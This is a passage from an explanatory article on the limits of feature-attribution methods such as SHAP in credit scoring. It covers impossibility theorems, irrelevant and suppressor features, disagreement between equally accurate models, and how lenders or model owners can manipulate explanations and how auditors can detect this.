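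Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and *linearity*, which means that in a model made of separate curves, a feature's contribution depends only on its own curve. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a feature that can vary around the applicant's value, a reference population with some values outside that range, and a class of models rich enough to continue any behaviour inside the range as simple straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

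Now suppose a user has to decide between two possible behaviours near the applicant, such as a rising score and a falling one. The user sees only the contributions, but may apply any rule to them. Let specificity be the probability of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model that behaves that way. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

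A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1. The proof generalises the table by keeping the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changing the model elsewhere until the contribution takes any chosen value.

The theorem limits what people can infer from Shapley values, which satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once.

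The worst-case result matters little unless trained models sometimes look like curve B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They moved features by up to 10% of their range and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. These tests favor methods that measure small changes, so the results are evidence against using Shapley values as advice about what to change, but not against using them to divide up a score.

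### Where the theorem stops

In a linear model, dividing a feature's contribution by the feature's distance from the reference gives its coefficient, which describes the feature's effect everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly.

Partial knowledge of the model also helps. If the lender prevents the score from falling as card use rises, as Nair and colleagues did with some of their features, curves B and D are impossible. A positive contribution could still come from A or C, so the applicant can't be sure that a small reduction in card use would help.

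An explainable boosting machine could learn any of the four curves, so its contributions are just as ambiguous to someone who sees nothing else, such as an applicant who receives only a ranked list. But an analyst can look at the whole curve.

The theorem doesn't cover yes/no features, which have no nearby values, but interactions can cause the same confusion. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 4 for high card use alone, 2 for a short history alone, 1 for both and 0 for neither. For an applicant with both, high card use gets a Shapley value of 1.5, although removing it would raise the score from 1 to 2. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attributing the output to groups of features avoids it.

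Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. In the running example, f = 2D + U + 3US, one extra query shows that low card use would have reduced the applicant's score from 6 to 2. Continuous features need more queries. They estimate that if changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 evaluations would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The estimate assumes a known limit on how steep the model can be, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

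### An irrelevant feature at the top of the list

A second line of criticism targets Shapley values in particular. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) starts from sets of features that guarantee a decision. If the features in such a set keep the applicant's values, the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Otherwise it is *irrelevant*.

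Their example is a classifier with four yes/no inputs. In an invented lending version with the same logic, a bank sends an application to a human reviewer if the applicant is new to the bank and fails exactly one of three checks. One applicant is new and passes all three, so the application skips review. Passing all three checks guarantees this outcome for new and existing customers alike, so the checks are relevant and being new is irrelevant.

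To calculate the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 possible inputs as equally common:

| Checks known to be passed | Chance of review | Chance if the applicant is also known to be new | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value of being new is the average of the last column, 0.172. Each passed check gets −0.120. Being new therefore has the largest absolute value, even though it made no difference to this applicant's outcome.

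A relevant feature can also get a score of 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model that outputs 1 whenever its first feature is on. When that feature is off, the model outputs 1.5 if the second feature is on and −0.5 if both are off. For a case with both features on, the first guarantees the output by itself. But learning its value raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if the second feature is unknown, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is known. These changes cancel, so the first feature gets 0, while the second, which is irrelevant, gets 0.25.

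Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. An irrelevant feature ranked first in only 1.9% of the functions, and in 0.16% of all function-input pairs. These rates don't carry over to lending, because most of the functions are far more tangled than a typical credit model.

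### Replies and repaired scores

Considering the signs of the attributions solves this problem for the bank's classifier, but not in general. Being new pushes towards a review, so someone who wants to know why there was no review could drop that feature and keep the three checks. But in 11.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to yes/no functions with any number of inputs, and Létoffé and colleagues give examples with continuous features and no sudden jumps in the output. Both address another possible objection, that the examples are artificial. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that most of the examples have only one explanation, so the choice between two definitions of a minimal explanation makes no difference in them.

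The strongest reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Shapley values divide the gap between this applicant's result, 0, and the average of 3/16, and being new does raise the average chance of a review. Relevance is about what guarantees the decision. If the bank instead compares the applicant with an existing customer who passed all three checks, there is no gap to divide and being new gets a value of 0. The examples show that a large Shapley value doesn't prove a feature mattered to this decision, but they don't show an error in dividing the gap.

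Marques-Silva and Huang's group has since moved closer to this view. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the function v, which assigns a value to each set of known features, and keeps Shapley's formula. Its repaired v is 1 if the set guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. For the bank's applicant, each check now gets 1/3 and being new gets 0.

The repaired scores also suit the running example. High card use guarantees a refusal together with either the late payment or the short history, and the other two features can't do so without it. Card use completes a guarantee in four of the six possible orders, and the other features do so in one each:

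| Feature | Shapley value of the score | Repaired value for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| High card use | 2.5 | 2/3 |
| Late payment | 2 | 1/6 |
| Short history | 1.5 | 1/6 |

The tie is right because the late payment and the short history are interchangeable in the lender's decision rule. However, the repaired values contain no information about points, so they would be the same for an applicant who had narrowly missed approval.

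They are also hard to compute. Proving that a set of features guarantees a decision can be impractical for a complex model, so nuSHAP, the group's software, can check a sample of cases instead. The guarantee then holds only for that sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on the iris flower dataset and 0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. Low overlap also doesn't show which software is better, since the two measure different things.

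*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops related scores, including some based on the Banzhaf index, which gives every set of features the same weight. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining database query answers, mentions the doubts about SHAP's guarantees and suggests other measures derived from Shapley values.

### Features that help only by cancelling noise

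An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Suppose a card balance is A = H + N, where H reflects how heavily someone borrows and N how long ago they were paid. H and N are unrelated, and only heavy borrowing leads to default. The lender can't observe H, but it records A and works out N from the applicant's payday. Its best score is A − N, which equals H. An attribution would correctly show that the score depends on N, but readers could wrongly conclude that time since payday affects default.

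An applicant has a balance of A = 5 and a payday timing of N = 3, where each averages 0. The contributions are +5 for the balance and −3 for payday timing. Removing the payday feature would change the score by 3 points, so the list of contributions passes any test based on deleting single features. But people who were paid long ago default exactly as often as everyone else. A reader who treats the listed features as risk factors will wrongly conclude that having been paid long ago protects against default.

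Statisticians call a feature like N a *suppressor variable*. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues used examples from brain imaging to warn that suppressors make the weights of linear models easy to misread. In 2023, Rick Wilming, Haufe and colleagues derived the results of a range of popular explanation methods on a two-feature problem of this kind, and found that most gave the suppressor non-zero importance. Haufe's group has argued that researchers should define what a correct explanation is before designing methods to meet that definition.

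Filling in missing features conditionally reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If H and N vary equally, the best estimate of H from a balance of 5 is 2.5, while N alone doesn't help estimate H. The conditional Shapley values are then 2.25 for the balance and −0.25 for payday timing.

An ordinary scorecard would ignore payday timing (N) because every range of N is equally common among defaulters and non-defaulters, so its weight of evidence is always zero. The scorecard's list of reasons would look more sensible, but its predictions would be less accurate because it couldn't remove the noise from the balance. A refusal letter has to name what the model used, so a lender with the more accurate model may have to mention payday timing and explain that it corrects the balance.

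### Equally good models, different reasons

Lenders can usually train many models that predict default about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out that such models may rely on different features, so accuracy alone can't justify choosing one of them.

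Models can predict the same class for a case but rank its features differently. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (March 2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. On average, all five models predicted the same class for 68% of the test cases. Thackshanaramana compared their SHAP rankings only on those cases. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

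A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

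The differences affect the top-ranked features, which are the ones people read. For 199 of 200 people in an income dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction but differed in at least one of their top three features. XGBoost's were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. In the COMPAS reoffending data, the top feature behind a high-risk prediction was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

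Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The comparison matched models on the predicted class, but one model can predict default with a probability of 51% and another with 99%, so their attributions explain different scores. Logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79% against about 82% for the trees. In a controlled test, pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the models in each XGBoost pair were probably identical. Two neural networks also disagreed nearly as much as a linear model and a tree model did.

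In the accompanying theorem, the gap comes from interactions, which trees can represent and linear models can't. Curved effects would also produce a gap, even without interactions, because linear models can't represent them either. Neither point undermines the basic finding that models can make the same prediction but have different feature attributions.

### Keeping only what good models agree on

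Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features carry the same information. Training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this is to report a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete. "Incomplete" here means that the ranking doesn't order every pair of features, and is unrelated to whether contributions add up. Caraker et al. checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

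Their theorem concerns rankings for a whole model, not for one person. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They propose averaging the importance scores from many models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. They report that fewer than 1% of orderings flip when at least 25 models are averaged.

If a lender decides with one model but explains the decision with Shapley values averaged over 25, the refusal letter partly describes 24 models that played no role in the decision. The lender can avoid this by basing the decision on the average of the 25 models' scores. Since Shapley values are additive, their average is then the exact explanation of the averaged score, provided that all 25 sets of values use the same reference.

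Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in 2023, which keeps an ordering only if all the models with nearly the best accuracy agree on it. Suppose three good models give one applicant these contributions:

| | Late payment | High card use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Second model | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Third model | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

All three models rank the late payment and the card use above the short history, so the lender would keep those orderings. The models disagree about whether the late payment or the card use matters more, so the lender would name both without ranking one above the other. If the lender admits more models, they are likely to agree on fewer orderings.

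Thackshanaramana instead suggests a reliability score for each case, defined as the average rank correlation over all pairs of models. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The cut-offs come from the same datasets as these results, so a lender would have to test them on its own data.

### Why native attributions don't escape

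Contributions read directly from a model show exactly what that model added up, but they still depend on which model was chosen. If a lender's data contain two identical columns of late-payment records, D and C, the scorecards 2D and 2C give every applicant the same score. Both have exact native contributions, but the first attributes the score to D and the second to C. Grouping the columns fixes this case. Features such as income and the ratio of debt to income are harder to merge because, although related, they mean different things to an applicant.

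On a linear model, KernelSHAP's values match the centred contributions, so the logistic regression's rankings in the March 2026 study were native rankings apart from sampling error. They still disagreed with the rankings from the trees.

### Explanations from a dishonest lender

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that the owner of a biased model can also deliberately manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. Both methods query the model with artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real applicant. The owner can have the model apply a discriminatory rule to realistic records and a harmless rule to the rest, so that the explanations mostly reflect the harmless rule. In tests on three datasets, including German Credit, explanations of models that decided by race or sex alone often ranked an unrelated feature first.

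Completeness offers little protection against manipulation. Suppose a model with 20 features adds 10 points to the score of real applicants from one racial group, and gives a score of 0 to every artificial record that mixes the applicant's features with the reference's. The reference is a real person from another group who also scores 0. Whatever order the features are switched in from the reference's values to the applicant's, the 10 points appear only at the last step, when the record becomes the applicant's own. Every feature is last equally often, so each gets 0.5 points. These attributions add up to the correct total, but they make race look no more important than any other feature.

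Several defences make the artificial records more realistic, either by sampling them from a model of the data or by switching related features together. A defence proposed by Carmichael and Scheirer in 2023 looks for signs that a model treats the explainer's queries differently from real cases and filters out the suspicious queries. These defences make the deception harder, but their effectiveness depends on how well the defender can imitate real applicants.

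They also don't help if the lender manipulates the comparison instead of the model. Laberge and colleagues showed in 2022 that carefully chosen background cases can make a sensitive feature look less important, and that an auditor may not detect the biased sample. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the background cases independently. Two surveys from July 2026 suggest that the wider problem remains open. Sarpong and Commey list adversarial manipulation among the common failures of attribution methods, and Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable or manipulable.

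Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that better algorithms can't solve the problem when the two sides have opposed interests, as when a lender wants its refusal to stand and the applicant may want to challenge it. Many explanations of the same decision are defensible, the lender chooses among them, and the applicant usually can't query the model to check. Because there is no agreed correct explanation, the applicant can't show that the lender chose badly. The objection doesn't apply to an engineer debugging a model, who has no such conflict.

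Regulators could weaken this argument by specifying the method and the reference in advance and giving auditors access to the model. US credit rules leave lenders some choice of method and comparison group.

A scorecard prevents the trick with artificial records because it applies the same table of points to every record. But a lender can still choose a model for the explanations it produces. In the income data, among people who got the same prediction from both models, sex was usually one of the top three features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. A company that wanted to keep sex off the list could choose XGBoost and cite its higher accuracy. The "relationship" column, which XGBoost gave more weight to, has separate categories for husbands and wives, so it largely reveals the sex of married people. To find out whether sex affects the decisions, an auditor would have to change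 both columns together and score the same people again.
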